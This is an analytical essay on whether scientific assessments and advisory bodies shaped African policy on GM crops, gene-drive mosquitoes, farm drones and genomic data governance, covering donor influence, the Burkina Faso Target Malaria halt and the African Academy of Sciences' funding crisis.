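Foreign governments were trying to influence African rules on genetically modified crops well before either assessment appeared. A 2007 SciDev.Net report by Steffens describes competing efforts by the United States and Germany. The United States paid to train scientists in countries such as Ghana, Kenya, Malawi and Uganda to run field trials in line with its own approach, which accepts a modified product if it is essentially equivalent to the ordinary one. All four countries appear in the UN Economic Commission for Africa's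 list of countries running trials. Germany funded the AU's biosafety project and its precautionary Model Law. The Model Law had less effect, probably in part because the AU has no authority over its members' rules.

This suggests that donors had influence, although American trainers may have chosen countries that already wanted trials. Training also did not guarantee final approval. Uganda ran trials on many local crops, and its parliament passed a biosafety bill in 2017 and again in 2018, but President Museveni refused to sign it both times.

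Seed companies also had an obvious interest. Fig, a South African critic of the technology, wrote that multinational seed companies and foundations such as Gates and Rockefeller were putting enormous pressure on African governments to approve modified crops. He saw "Freedom to Innovate" as the clearest sign that the AU had joined in. Monsanto's role in Burkina Faso partly supports his view, but the company lost its market there once local buyers disliked the product, even though the government had approved it and farmers were satisfied with it.

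Pressure from Europe worked in the other direction. According to Times Higher Education's *Betting on the seeds of change*, the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues that worries about modified food in rich countries have kept a useful technology from African farmers. A country that sells vegetables to European supermarkets, for example, may lose customers if it also grows modified food. Burkina Faso, Kenya and Nigeria all approved modified cotton first, as one would expect if governments feared for their food exports. But companies also had insect-resistant cotton ready to sell, while modified versions of most African food crops still needed years of work, so the order of approval doesn't show that export fears were the reason.

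Drought best explains why Kenya lifted its ban when it did. But hunger does not always lead governments to accept modified crops. Zambia refused modified maize as food aid in 2002, when millions of its people were short of food, and officials cited concerns about safety and exports to Europe. High food prices can't explain Burkina Faso's approval of a modified crop, because the crop was cotton.

### Could governments pick the report that suited them?

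At least nine governments (Cameroon, Gambia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, Togo, Uganda and Zambia) took part in the Cairo meeting that endorsed the panel's report, and then approved IAASTD's sub-Saharan summary 17 months later, although the two assessments conflicted. Sceptics expect each government to quote whichever report agrees with it, but this overlap suggests otherwise. The governments did not have to choose between the reports, because approving either one committed them to nothing specific. Different ministries may also have been involved, since the Cairo meeting was for science ministers and IAASTD was about farming.

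The same nine governments later adopted very different policies. Nigeria approved three crops, while Zambia, where Steffens found an informal ban in 2007, remained one of the most cautious countries on the continent. Since these governments had approved both reports, the difference suggests that neither report decided their policies.

Companies and campaigners chose between the two assessments. The seed industry abandoned IAASTD and its allies promoted "Freedom to Innovate", while GMWatch celebrated the 58 governments that had approved IAASTD's findings. Nature's editors cited the panel behind "Freedom to Innovate" as proof that opponents could agree if they met in person. But the panel reached consensus partly by keeping to general principles. Both Juma and Egziabher could support biotechnology "with appropriate safeguards", and the disagreement resumed when a government had to specify the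 safeguards.

When Kenya's cabinet lifted the ban in 2022, it cited reports from the country's biosafety authority, the World Health Organization, the FAO and the food safety agencies of the United States and the European Union. It did not cite the AU panel or IAASTD.

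## The African Union's technology panel, gene drives and drones

In 2016, nine years after "Freedom to Innovate" first appeared, the African Union set up another panel to advise it on new technology. The High-Level African Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET) covers much more than modified crops, with priorities ranging from water purification to artificial intelligence. Its first three reports dealt with gene drives against malaria, drones for farming, and microgrids, which are small local electricity networks. African foreign ministers responded to all three in a single decision in January 2018. At the time, drones were already on sale, but gene drives existed only in laboratories and were already controversial.

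### Who asked for the panel and who paid

In July 2016, the AU summit approved a request from the committee of ministers for education, science and technology. It asked for NEPAD, the AU's development agency, to work with the AU Commission on advising governments about emerging technologies, including the rules and ethical standards these would need. The Commission's chairperson, Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, then appointed a panel of ten experts. Calestous Juma, who had co-chaired the earlier panel, and Yaye Kène Gassama, a former research minister of Senegal, led it together until Juma's death. The other members came from universities, academies and research institutes in Africa and North America.

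According to AUDA-NEPAD, as the development agency now calls itself, a government can ask the panel for advice on any issue that affects regional cooperation. The panel sends its reports to the Commission's chairperson, who passes them to the summit. Staff from NEPAD and the Commission do research and help write the reports, but the conclusions are supposed to be the panel's own. For the gene-drive report, eight of the eleven people named as researchers worked for NEPAD.

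NEPAD was also receiving money to work on gene drives. The Gates Foundation's *African Union Development Agency* (2015) records a $3.28 million commitment to the agency in November 2015, eight months before the summit approved the ministers' request. The grant record does not name APET. The grant's stated purpose was general, to help African leaders make informed decisions about emerging technologies, but the foundation filed it under malaria. MESA's *Gene Drive*, an entry in a database of malaria research, lists the same grant under a project title that begins with "Gene Drive".

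A second donor, the American funder Open Philanthropy, was more explicit. It gave NEPAD $2.35 million over three years for the "evaluation, preparation, and potential deployment" of gene drives in parts of Africa. Good Ventures' *NEPAD Planning and Coordinating Agency* (2017) dates the award to April 2017. The money was for training regulators, taking politicians and community members on study tours, and writing guidelines. Both donors later gave the agency more money, and they also fund Target Malaria, the research consortium that hopes to release gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa.

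None of this proves the donors chose the panel's conclusions. APET picked its ten priority technologies after a survey, and Open Philanthropy says it supports gene drives only if they prove safe and ethical and regulators and affected communities agree. But the agency that did most of the research for the report already had a budget for preparing for the technology's use, which weakens the report's claim to independence.

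### What the panel advised

A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it and the gene can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. In an idealised case, if 1% of mosquitoes started with a drive that always worked and did them no harm, about 72% would carry it seven generations later.

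Researchers want to use gene drives either to spread a gene that stops mosquitoes from passing on the malaria parasite or to leave so few fertile females that the population collapses. In its June 2018 report, *Gene Drives for Malaria Control and Elimination in Africa*, the African Union's panel reported that scientists had done both in the laboratory. It also cited models in which releasing even small numbers of gene-drive mosquitoes, combined with bed nets, eliminated malaria from several African settings within a few years.

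The panel had good reason to look for new methods, because the AU wanted to eliminate malaria by 2030 and the experts consulted doubted that existing methods would be enough. In 2016 there were 216 million cases of malaria worldwide, about 90% of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Bed nets and indoor spraying had prevented hundreds of millions of cases since 2000, but mosquitoes in every country of the region had developed some resistance to the insecticides, and nets do little against mosquitoes that bite outdoors.

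The panel told governments that "Africa should invest in the development and regulation of gene drive technology". It recommended that scientists register their studies and review one another's field tests, partly because it feared "misuse and improper trials". It also wanted health and environmental regulators to work together and neighbouring countries to share rules. A mosquito released in one country can fly into the next, so a regional panel was better placed to give this advice than a national one.

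The panel warned that products were many years away, yet predicted that the benefits would "almost certainly be extensive". It had little basis for near certainty, because it did not yet know whether the method would work outdoors. Its own list of unanswered questions included how quickly mosquitoes would evolve resistance to a drive, how a drive would interact with nets and medicines, and how genes moved between wild populations.

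### The heads of state committed themselves first

The order of events limits how much credit the report can have for the AU's support of gene drives:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | The Gates Foundation funds NEPAD's work on emerging technologies |
| July 2016 | The AU summit approves the request for advice |
| October 2016 | NEPAD holds a first regional consultation, in Accra |
| April 2017 | Open Philanthropy funds NEPAD's work on gene drives |
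| June 2017 | Consultations follow in Nairobi and Gaborone |
| July 2017 | The AU's heads of state commit to investing in gene drives |
| January 2018 | The AU's foreign ministers take note of the panel's analysis |
| February 2018 | NEPAD holds a consultation in Libreville |
| June 2018 | The panel launches its first three reports |

The African Union's *Assembly of the Union Twenty-Ninth Ordinary Session* (2017) records that in July 2017 the heads of state promised to "invest in the development and regulation of the gene-drive technology", along with new insecticides, nets, diagnostic tests and medicines. They named no sum and did not mention the panel. The panel's finished report cannot have prompted the promise, because it discusses a World Health Organization meeting held that August and September. The wording of the panel's main recommendation is so close to the promise that the panel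 probably took it from there.

Panel members or NEPAD staff may have influenced the leaders before the report was ready. They had consulted officials from eastern and southern Africa in the last two weeks of June, and the leaders asked NEPAD to help carry out the 2017 commitment. But NEPAD's staff could have put gene drives on the agenda without a panel, and they had money from two donors to work on the subject. The AU's malaria target also gave leaders their own reason to support any promising method. The report fails the first test of cause for the commitment, and other explanations fit at least as well.

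### What the foreign ministers decided in 2018

The Executive Council, made up of the AU's foreign ministers, considered the panel's work in January 2018. In the *Decision on the Reports of the Specialised Technical Committees (STCs)*, the ministers took note of APET's progress and of "its analysis of the first three emerging technologies". They asked the AU and its member states "to harness these emerging technologies for development initiatives".

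Taking note of a document normally means acknowledging it without approving its contents. The ministers used "endorses" in the same part of the decision for a plan for an online university and a programme for teaching skills to young people, but they used neither that word nor "adopts" for APET's analysis.

Two other passages make the decision more favourable to the panel than "takes note" suggests. In one, the ministers ask governments to harness the technologies, which goes further than praising a report. In the other, the opening paragraph, they adopt all the recommendations of the specialised committees, including the science committee's. If that committee had recommended approving APET's advice, a lawyer could argue that the ministers approved it too. That reading would be generous, because the ministers then dealt with APET separately and in weaker words.

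Later accounts are less precise. AUDA-NEPAD says on its website that the heads of state endorsed the panel's recommendations at the January 2018 summit. In a post on the website of Unitaid, a global health agency, an AU representative says that African ministers and the Executive Council endorsed the recommendation on gene drives. The AU did support gene drives, as the 2017 commitment shows, but that did not amount to approving APET's report. A similar confusion had arisen over "Freedom to Innovate".

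The 2018 decision reaches level three because it is a formal decision that refers to the panel's work. It also passes the first two tests of cause. But on gene drives, it added little to what the heads of state had promised six months earlier. It set no deadline, provided no money and did not explain how a government could harness gene-drive mosquitoes, which no one was ready to release. The consultation in Libreville, which brought in officials from central Africa, took place the following month.

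### The argument over one word at Sharm el-Sheikh

The AU's support for gene drives mattered more in November 2018, when the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. Their draft decision called for a precautionary approach, with two alternative wordings in brackets. Under the first, governments would apply the approach "with regard to" the release of organisms containing gene drives. Under the second, they would apply it "and refrain from" releasing them, which would have amounted to a moratorium.

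The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 18 November 2018* (2018) records that the African Group, which negotiates for the continent's governments, preferred "with regard to" and wanted regulators to assess each case separately. Brazil, Canada, India, New Zealand and Switzerland were among the countries that agreed. Bolivia, Thailand, El Salvador and Egypt wanted governments to refrain. The European Union proposed, as a compromise, that governments refrain unless someone had assessed the risks and put safeguards in place.

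Governments settled on something close to the European proposal but left out the word "refrain". The final text, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*, calls on governments to "only consider" releasing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, under three conditions:

1. Scientists have carried out a sound risk assessment for the case in question.
2. Measures are in place to avoid or reduce harm, "as appropriate".
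3. Where appropriate, and in line with national law, someone has sought or obtained the consent or involvement of the indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

The African Group avoided a moratorium, but it had to accept conditions that apply to field trials as well as full releases. Mayet, Lim and Sirinathsinghji, three critics of the technology, argued that these conditions were in effect a moratorium in Africa, where few countries could assess such risks. The phrases "where appropriate" and "sought or obtained" allow a government to proceed without the consent of affected communities, although the three critics wrote that those communities "must" give it.

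APET's report had come out five months earlier and recommended much the same approach as the African position. Mayet and colleagues thought the Group had adopted a position already prepared by the AU. As critics, they had no reason to flatter the panel, so their account is some evidence of its influence. But the heads of state had committed themselves to gene drives before the panel reported, and Canada and New Zealand took the same side without APET's advice. The panel may have made it easier for African negotiators to present a common view, though that view was not unanimous. Egypt, an AU member and the host of the conference, wanted the word "refrain", and sources at the talks told Saez (2018), in *Gene Editing*, that Madagascar supported a moratorium.

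### Who spoke for Africa?

In ETC Group's *Do Not Betray Africa on SynBio and Gene Drives* (2018), more than thirty African farmers', church and environmental groups objected to the position taken in their name. They did not feel represented by the delegates of Nigeria and South Africa, who spoke for the African Group, and accused them of repeating the views of companies and private foundations. The groups also pointed out that many African countries still struggled to regulate ordinary genetically modified crops.

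Mayet and colleagues also alleged that the Gates Foundation had paid for around 35 African delegates to attend, but gave no source for the figure. They accused the AU of forming its position among regulators and scientists who already favoured biotechnology, while shutting out African campaign groups. The acknowledgements in APET's report lend this complaint some support. The panel thanks biosafety authorities and ministries in 51 countries for supporting its consultations, but lists no campaign group among these institutions.

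APET's report lists mosquitoes' resistance to a gene drive among the subjects that scientists needed to study before anyone could judge whether the method worked. The critics were therefore also unfair to the panel when they wrote that the AU ignored the likelihood that such resistance would evolve.

African officials defended their position in *AU drums support for synthetic biology, gene drives* (Isaac, 2018), an article for a group that promotes biotechnology. Rufus Ebegba, the head of Nigeria's biosafety agency, said that "refrain" meant "stopping the clock" and would end research. Sangwani Phiri, of Malawi's environment ministry, thought the word would hold back developing countries in particular. Oumar Traore, who ran Burkina Faso's national biosafety laboratory, wanted scientists to be free to prepare for diseases before they got out of control.

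Ebegba exaggerated, because the disputed word applied to releases, not to laboratory work. He was right that researchers cannot learn how modified mosquitoes behave in the wild without eventually releasing some. None of the three officials answered the complaint about funding. Accepting a donor's money doesn't show that a government has adopted the donor's opinion, and African governments had their own reasons to want a new way to fight malaria. But the same foundation was paying for the research, for part of the AU agency's advice on it and, if the allegation is true, for some of the negotiators' travel, so an African farmer would have reason to wonder whose priorities came first.

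### A second report, then a halt in Burkina Faso

AUDA-NEPAD launched APET's second gene-drive report in February 2025, at an event alongside the AU summit in Addis Ababa. *AUDA-NEPAD launches the 2nd edition APET report on gene drives for malaria* (Mugoya, 2025) lists the report's nine recommendations. The panel again recommended shared rules, stronger regulators and case-by-case assessment. It also proposed a consortium of AU members to take the technology from closed facilities to field trials, and African companies with public and private shareholders to bring it to market. Mugoya manages regulatory affairs for Target Malaria, so this favourable account comes from an organisation that would benefit from the advice.

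The panel still saw a need for sustainable funding and more coordinated support nearly eight years after the heads of state promised to invest. A launch alongside a summit also carries less weight than a summit decision, which could have given the consortium a budget or a legal basis.

The consortium's scientists had worked at a public health research institute in Bobo-Dioulasso, Burkina Faso, since 2012. In 2019 they released their first strain of modified mosquitoes, which had no gene drive. Their next strain carried a change that makes males father almost only sons. Male mosquitoes do not bite, so fewer daughters would mean fewer insects able to spread malaria. This strain had no gene drive either, and researchers hoped to learn from it before moving on to a strain with one.

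Target Malaria (2025) lists three national approvals for the release. The National Biosafety Agency authorised it on 11 July 2025, the agency for environmental assessments gave a favourable opinion four days later, and the national health research ethics committee also agreed. The consortium says the villages at its field sites had consented. On 11 August its team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan, according to *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025).

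A week later the authorities told the scientists to stop. On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended all the project's activities in the country. APAnews (2025) reports that officials had sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes and would destroy the remaining samples. *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) describes how they also treated the village with insecticide to kill the released males. The research ministry also supervises the biosafety agency that had approved the release six weeks earlier.

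The government cited a lack of public support, according to the published summary of Kupferschmidt's article, which also describes a disinformation campaign against the project. A coalition of Burkinabè campaign groups openly opposed the project, arguing that the effects of gene drives on health and ecosystems were unknown and might be irreversible. Its spokesman, Ali Tapsoba, acknowledged that the mosquitoes did not yet carry a drive, but objected to the plan to add one later. He had argued against the project at Sharm el-Sheikh in 2018.

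Politics probably mattered as well. Pulse Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates backed anti malaria project* (2025) reports that Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler who took power in 2022, has sought to reduce foreign influence and has withdrawn the licences of several international organisations. A project with American money and mosquito eggs from London and Italy was an obvious target. Burkina Faso had turned against modified cotton a decade earlier because the fibre sold for less, but the mosquitoes had caused no known damage when the government ordered them destroyed.

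APET was not responsible for most of this. Target Malaria had arrived in the country four years before the AU set up the panel, and national agencies approved its work under their own rules. The AU's optimistic statements evidently did not open the door to releases in Burkina Faso, contrary to what the African Centre for Biodiversity, which Mayet directs, had claimed in an article reposted by GMWatch.

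The halt nevertheless exposed a gap in the panel's strategy. Its reports and much of the donors' money focused on giving regulators the knowledge and procedures to judge modified mosquitoes. Burkina Faso's regulators judged them, but ministers overruled the result within weeks. The panel had recommended early talks with the public, and the scientists had held them in the villages, but this did not protect the project once opposition became national. The AU's 2017 commitment, which could not bind member states, did not protect it either.

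The decision also affected Uganda, where another Target Malaria team was preparing its own modified mosquitoes. Jonathan Kayondo, who leads the team, told Nakkazi he was surprised, because his colleagues in Burkina Faso had obtained every approval they needed. The Ugandan scientists had expected to build on data from Burkina Faso, and without it they face delays, higher costs and possibly a different design for their field studies.

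### Farm drones had fewer enemies and also spread slowly

The drone report suggests that opposition to gene drives is not enough to explain why APET's advice had so little effect. Farmers elsewhere were already using drones, and flying one over a field does nothing irreversible to the neighbours' land. The foreign ministers asked governments to harness drones in the same sentence as gene drives. APET then launched both reports on the same day in Kigali, as ISAAA's *AU Launches Report on Emerging Technologies Expected to Spur Africa Development* (2018) records.

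The panel had high hopes for drones. In *African Union High Level Panel for Emerging Technologies (APET)*, a set of slides for a UN meeting, Gassama (2018) said that drones would help farmers make decisions in real time and adjust their use of water, fertiliser and pesticides. For instance, a drone with the right camera can show which corner of a field is short of water, so the farmer does not have to irrigate all of it.

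Three years after the ministers' decision, the panel's secretariat acknowledged in a blog post that uptake had been "sluggish". It blamed high costs, unsuitable infrastructure, a shortage of skilled people and restrictive rules. *High time the African Union gave drone technology the real chance it* (2021), an editorial in Drone News Africa, quoted the post and complained that the AU had yet to commit to any technology across the continent, that some countries banned commercial drones altogether, and that most operators elsewhere had to fight their governments for a licence. A trade publication has an interest in looser rules, but the panel's own staff gave much the same explanation.

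The best-known African drone programmes of the period carried medicines. Rwanda and Ghana let the American company Zipline deliver medical supplies, and the Democratic Republic of Congo worked with the company Swoop Aero to reach remote areas. Rwanda's deliveries began in 2016, before APET had published anything. Each government wanted a particular service and found a company to provide it, which explains the programmes without reference to the panel's report on farming.

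Governments could have removed only one obstacle on the secretariat's list, restrictive rules, without buying much, though they would still have needed aviation officials who could decide where drones may fly and who may fly them. APET could recommend drone rules but could not write them, and the 2018 decision did not ask any national aviation authority to report on progress. In April 2022 the panel met in Johannesburg to discuss, among other things, strengthening its position within the AU, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *The African Union High Level Panel on Emerging Technologies Appoints Two New* (2022).

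Drone News Africa was more positive about the East African Community, which then had six members. The bloc's aviation safety agency was working to align the members' aviation rules and already inspected aircraft and airports in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Unlike APET, the agency had inspectors and a defined job in enforcing the rules.

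## The African Academy of Sciences and the limits of advice without secure funding

The African Union's technology panel at least had a summit decision behind it, but the African Academy of Sciences has no government mandate. Founded in 1985 and based in Nairobi, it is a society of eminent scientists who elect new fellows for the quality of their research. The AU Commission officially recognises the academy, as the InterAcademy Council's *Enhancing the Capacity of African Science Academies* (2015) notes, but nobody has to ask for its advice or respond to it. The academy chooses its own subjects and has to find the money to study them.

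The African Academy of Sciences' *Scientific prioritisation key to achieving the 2030 SDGs in Africa* (2021) lists the academy's three jobs: honouring excellent scientists, giving advice and running research programmes. Only the advice can count as scientific assessment. From 2019 the academy and AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, ran a priority-setting programme that produced such advice, with support from the Gates Foundation. Experts wrote reports on subjects such as food security, epidemics and maternal and child health. A board with members from governments, regional blocs and funding bodies checked the policy papers.

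The academy published three of these papers on 8 February 2021. The papers on climate change and genomics mainly recommended more research, training and equipment. The third proposed rules for research data and biological samples, so it is the academy's clearest attempt to change how governments regulate a technology.

### Who decides what happens to a blood sample?

A large genome study needs blood or saliva from thousands of people, and other researchers may want to use the results for decades. In the past, few African laboratories could analyse such samples, so researchers shipped them abroad. The African Academy of Sciences' *Africa’s century to prioritise data and biospecimen governance policies*, an interview with two people involved in the work, describes how a company can develop a drug or vaccine from the data and sell it at a profit without the people who gave the samples ever hearing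 about it.

In June 2019 the academy and AUDA-NEPAD convened 13 experts on law, ethics, genetics and intellectual property. *Give African research participants more say in genomic data, say scientists* (2021), a Nature news story reposted by H3Africa, reports that they convened the group because of concern that foreign funders and researchers had too much say over research priorities and data sharing in Africa. The group's report, the African Academy of Sciences' *Recommendations for Data and Biospecimen Governance in Africa* (2021), is about a dozen pages long and relies heavily on the experts' own judgement. It is a thin assessment compared with an IPCC chapter, but the experts drew on published research to advise governments, funders and ethics boards.

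The committee's most contested advice concerned consent. *Connecting biospecimens and data*, a 2026 review, describes an American case in which researchers collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe to study diabetes, and others later used it without permission to study schizophrenia and population migration. Under "broad consent", a participant agrees at the start that researchers may re-use the sample for new questions, and an access committee decides who gets it. Under "tiered consent", the participant chooses whether to allow use in this study only, in later studies of the same disease, or in any health research. Under "dynamic consent", researchers stay in touch and the participant can follow how they use the sample.

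The academy's committee advised against broad consent for future re-use because it makes participants give up all their autonomy to researchers. It preferred dynamic consent but acknowledged that too few Africans were online for this to work, so it recommended tiered consent in the meantime.

There is a good case for broad consent. It lets scientists answer questions that nobody thought of when the samples were taken, and the access committees are supposed to be independent of researchers and funders. The academy's committee itself wanted researchers to combine data from different studies, which is harder if each participant has ticked a different box. The reply is that participants who tick the widest option give researchers nearly the same freedom, but by choice.

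The committee also wanted to replace the idea of owning data with "custodianship", under which whoever holds the data must look after it and answer for its use. It asked governments and institutions to write benefit-sharing into research agreements, and called for common African guidelines that national policies could follow. It suggested tracing samples with blockchain records, which many computers store so that no single user can alter them. This would help only if laboratories recorded every use, and a laboratory that broke the agreement could leave an entry out.

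The committee was partly concerned about a gap in international law. The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, covers physical samples of plants, animals and microbes but not, the committee noted, the digital sequences that scientists derive from them. No binding agreement covered human samples, so how much a community received depended on what its researchers could negotiate.

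The committee thought those researchers were in a weak position because most of their money came from abroad. It recommended keeping funders at "a healthy distance" from consent procedures. Godfrey Tangwa, a Cameroonian philosopher on the committee, told Nature that "everybody is afraid of annoying or upsetting the funders". The academy was in the same position as the researchers, since a foreign foundation had supported the programme behind the paper.

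### Did later rules draw on the paper?

The academy hoped that AUDA-NEPAD would put the recommendations before Africa's heads of state, who could then harmonise the rules across the continent. A suitable opportunity came about a year after publication, in February 2022, when the African Union's foreign ministers endorsed the *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022), which advises governments on managing personal, public and industrial data.

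The framework's opening pages and reference list show no link to the academy's paper. The acknowledgements name staff of the African Development Bank, the World Bank, several UN bodies and a network of data protection authorities, but nobody from the academy. The AU Commission lists more than a dozen agreements and initiatives that the framework builds on, but not the academy's recommendations. They are also missing from the references, which include works on competition between online platforms and the economics of data.

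An indirect link is possible, because AUDA-NEPAD helped convene the academy's committee and three AUDA-NEPAD staff contributed to the framework. But none of the three sat on the committee, and the two documents have different aims. The academy wanted to protect research participants, while the AU wanted data to flow across borders so that African companies could trade and innovate. The academy also argued against treating data as property, whereas the AU commissioner who introduced the framework wanted to preserve states' "sovereignty and ownership".

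Where the two agree, other sources explain the agreement at least as well. Both call for the benefits of data to be shared fairly, a common demand in African diplomacy. The framework also defines consent as "specific", which is in tension with broad consent, but its definition follows the EU's data protection law of 2016 almost word for word. The foreign ministers had asked for a data framework in February 2020, a year before the academy published anything on the subject. The paper therefore passes only the first test of cause, which is that it came before the decision.

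The framework leaves room for advice like the academy's, since it calls for governments to add sector-specific codes to their general rules. Few seem to have done so. According to *Connecting biospecimens and data*, most African countries have not fully put the framework into practice, and some have no specific law on genomic data. In *Biobanking in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Mohammadzadeh, Farjaminejad and colleagues (2025) reviewed rules on sample collections and data protection in 37 countries and found that the rules were still emerging, with little evidence of their impact.

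South Africa comes closest to the academy's position. In the third edition of its health research ethics guidelines, the National Department of Health (2024) says that nobody can privately own human biological material or data. *Why the South African National Health Research Ethics Council is wrong*, a forthcoming article, argues instead that South African law and university policies support private ownership, and that private ownership also makes it clear who is accountable for the material.

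That resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The academy based custodianship on ethics rather than strict law, while the South African council made a claim about existing national law. The council also has a statutory duty to revise its guidelines, so it didn't need the academy to prompt it. Even if the academy did influence the guidelines, the effect might not last, because they are now "suspended in part", according to the title of *The National Health Research Ethics Council 2024 Guidelines*, an article in a South African medical journal.

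### How the academy lost its funders

While the AU Commission was preparing its data framework in 2021, the academy was losing much of its staff. The losses stemmed from its third job, running research programmes. In 2015 the academy and the AU's development agency had set up a funding arm, the Alliance for Accelerating Excellence in Science in Africa (AESA), with backing from the Gates Foundation, the British medical charity Wellcome and the British government. AESA was meant to move decisions about research money from London and Seattle to Africa.

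Wellcome transferred two of its largest African programmes to AESA in 2016. One trained young scientists and had a first funding round of £60 million, and the other, the genomics project H3Africa, had a first round of £9 million, according to Research Professional News' *African Academy of Sciences governance row raises concerns over future of research*. By August 2020 the academy's staff were managing multi-year grants worth more than $250 million. A former employee later said that AESA had come to feel like "an organisation within an organisation".

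In July 2020 the academy's governing council suspended the executive director and announced an audit of salaries and benefits. The director said he had followed every procedure and that the auditors never interviewed him. The accounting firm Deloitte reported that some senior managers had received raises of up to 38% in 2018, when the council's limit was 5%, and that some senior staff had signed their own raise letters in other years. A second audit, by a law firm, identified one potential case of fraud. These details come from Nakweya's (2022) investigation for SciDev.Net, *Major research on hold in African Academy of Sciences crisis*. The academy did not tell Nakweya whether anyone had gone to court.

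Some fellows blamed the council instead. In January 2021, fourteen of them wrote to the funders asking them to protect AESA from the council's decisions. Ten days later the academy published the data paper, which said foreign funders already had too much power over African research.

Several funders withdrew on 31 July 2021, citing concerns about governance. The academy then made nearly half of its secretariat redundant. Research Professional News reports that it had 67 staff a year earlier, while Nakweya says about 100, so between 30 and 50 people probably lost their jobs. There is no sign that the funders left because of the paper's criticism. The row over salaries had begun seven months before the paper came out, and one of the departing funders had supported the work behind it.

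Wellcome hired the accounting firm PwC Kenya to manage its grants temporarily. In July 2022 Wellcome announced that three of its programmes would move to the Science for Africa Foundation, a new body in Nairobi, which would also receive £6.5 million over five years for running costs. Many of the academy's former senior managers had found work there, most of them in their old roles. The foundation did not answer Nakweya's questions about how it would avoid the same problems.

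The delay harmed scientists who had nothing to do with the dispute. A consortium that trains public health researchers could not admit 25 new doctoral students because a grant due in January 2021 still hadn't arrived in August 2022. Its co-director, Sharon Fonn, argued that funders should pay research institutions directly, since these would otherwise never learn to manage large sums. Himla Soodyall, who ran South Africa's academy, thought an academy could handle large grants with proper audits. She thought this would be easier for a national academy than for a continental one, whose staff and members are subject to many different rules.

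The crisis also hurt the academy's advisory work. The priority-setting programme belonged to AESA, so less than six months after publication, the data paper lost the team that was supposed to promote it. A short version for policymakers was still under review when the paper came out. But the crisis only partly explains why the paper had so little effect. The AU had given the data framework to its infrastructure department, which worked with telecoms bodies and development banks and had no obligation to consult a science academy. The AU's own technology panel kept its funding and formal role, and governments mostly did not use its advice either.

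### After the crisis

The academy survived and elected new leaders. In July 2024 its president, Lise Korsten, described plans for science diplomacy networks, closer contact with African scientists abroad and better relations with other academies, according to allAfrica. In 2022 scientists at several national academies had told Nakweya that they had little to do with the continental academy and thought it too focused on East Africa. Korsten also said that most data on drug-resistant infections come from rich countries and that African governments relying on them can end up with the wrong policies, which is a reason to have regional assessments.

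The academy has since contributed to the AU's science strategy to 2034. This put it in a better position than it had with the data framework, because contributors to a strategy can suggest priorities before ministers see a draft. But a ministry would still have to turn those priorities into a budget or a rule before they influenced technology.

The Science for Africa Foundation has begun giving its own advice, including a report on AI in health. Hospitals can already buy software that reads X-rays or helps nurses decide which patients to see first, and health ministries have to decide who checks that it works on local patients. The foundation can't require any ministry to respond to its report. Uptake would mean, for example, a medical regulator changing its approval rules and citing the report in the accompanying documents. A mention in a speech, or in the AU's separate work on AI strategy,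 would only reach level one. The foundation also depends on some of the same donors as the academy did, so its advisory work could be just as vulnerable if they left.

### What ten years of steady money bought

The African Science Academy Development Initiative (ASADI) gives some idea of what more secure funding can do for national academies. It ran from 2004 to early 2015 with $20 million from the Gates Foundation. The US National Academy of Sciences managed it and concentrated on five academies, in Cameroon, Ethiopia, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. Four others, including the African Academy of Sciences, received much less support. The programme taught staff to manage money, run studies and advise governments.

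The InterAcademy Council, a global organisation of science academies, evaluated the programme at the end. Its five-member panel visited the five main academies in 2014 and interviewed 102 people there, 57 from the academies and 45 from government, universities, companies or charities. The panel also spoke to eight other experts, sent out questionnaires and had each academy fill in a table on its own progress.

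The evaluation was less independent than this suggests. The academies chose which outsiders the panel met during its visits, and the programme paid for the evaluation. The council's board approved the report, and its members included the president of the American academy that had run the programme and the presidents of the Nigerian and South African academies that had benefited from it. However, outside experts reviewed the draft, and the panel published complaints about the programme, including that its American managers were overbearing and that its money was tied too closely to health.

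The panel concluded that the programme had met or exceeded all its targets:

| Aim | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academy staff trained | About 30 | 40, plus at least 30 other people |
| Policy advisory activities | At least 18 | At least 29 |
| Annual meetings of African academies | 9 | 9 by 2013 |

The evaluators compared the target of 30 staff with all 70 people trained and called the target "massively exceeded". The target covered only staff, and the programme trained about a third more of them than planned. But South Africa's academy did grow from 5 staff to 35, and Uganda's from 1 to 9. Cameroon's had only one employee and relied on its members to write reports.

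The evidence on what governments did with the training and reports is weaker. The InterAcademy Council's panel credited Cameroon's academy with helping to bring about a national programme that adds nutrients to food, and South Africa's with major changes in how the state funds doctoral students. It also reported that Ethiopia's biotechnology policies relied heavily on advice from the country's new academy. Ethiopia's parliament relaxed its strict biosafety law in 2015, so the academy may have influenced policy on genetically modified crops more than either of the large assessments did.

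These would be decisions at level three, but the panel relied mostly on what officials and other interviewees told it. It did not trace decisions through drafts or minutes, and interviewees nominated by an academy are unlikely to call its work useless. The panel acknowledged that it often could not attribute a change to the programme, because the academies would have developed over ten years anyway and some had other donors. It did not systematically compare the supported academies with those that got no support, or assess whether the $20 million was well spent.

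The evaluation also shows why studies that take years may come too late to influence policy. The American managers first wanted the academies to write long consensus reports like their own. These took a lot of staff time and often did not fit a ministry's timetable, so some academies turned to other methods. Nigeria's academy held meetings and trained officials in the Lagos health ministry to use research, and Ethiopia's paid consultants to draft reports that its members then reviewed. Several people told the panel that African governments work more closely with their advisers than Western ones do. That may help advice arrive in time, but it makes it harder for an academy to tell a minister something unwelcome.

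Six years before the African Academy of Sciences lost its funders, the evaluators warned that most of the academies they studied relied on project grants and might have to dismiss staff when a grant ended. They wanted governments to provide core funding without directing the academies' work, and academies to build endowments. Nigeria and Ethiopia had already given their academies endowment money, but the evaluators expected smaller economies to find this harder.

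## The International AI Safety Report and the decisions that followed it

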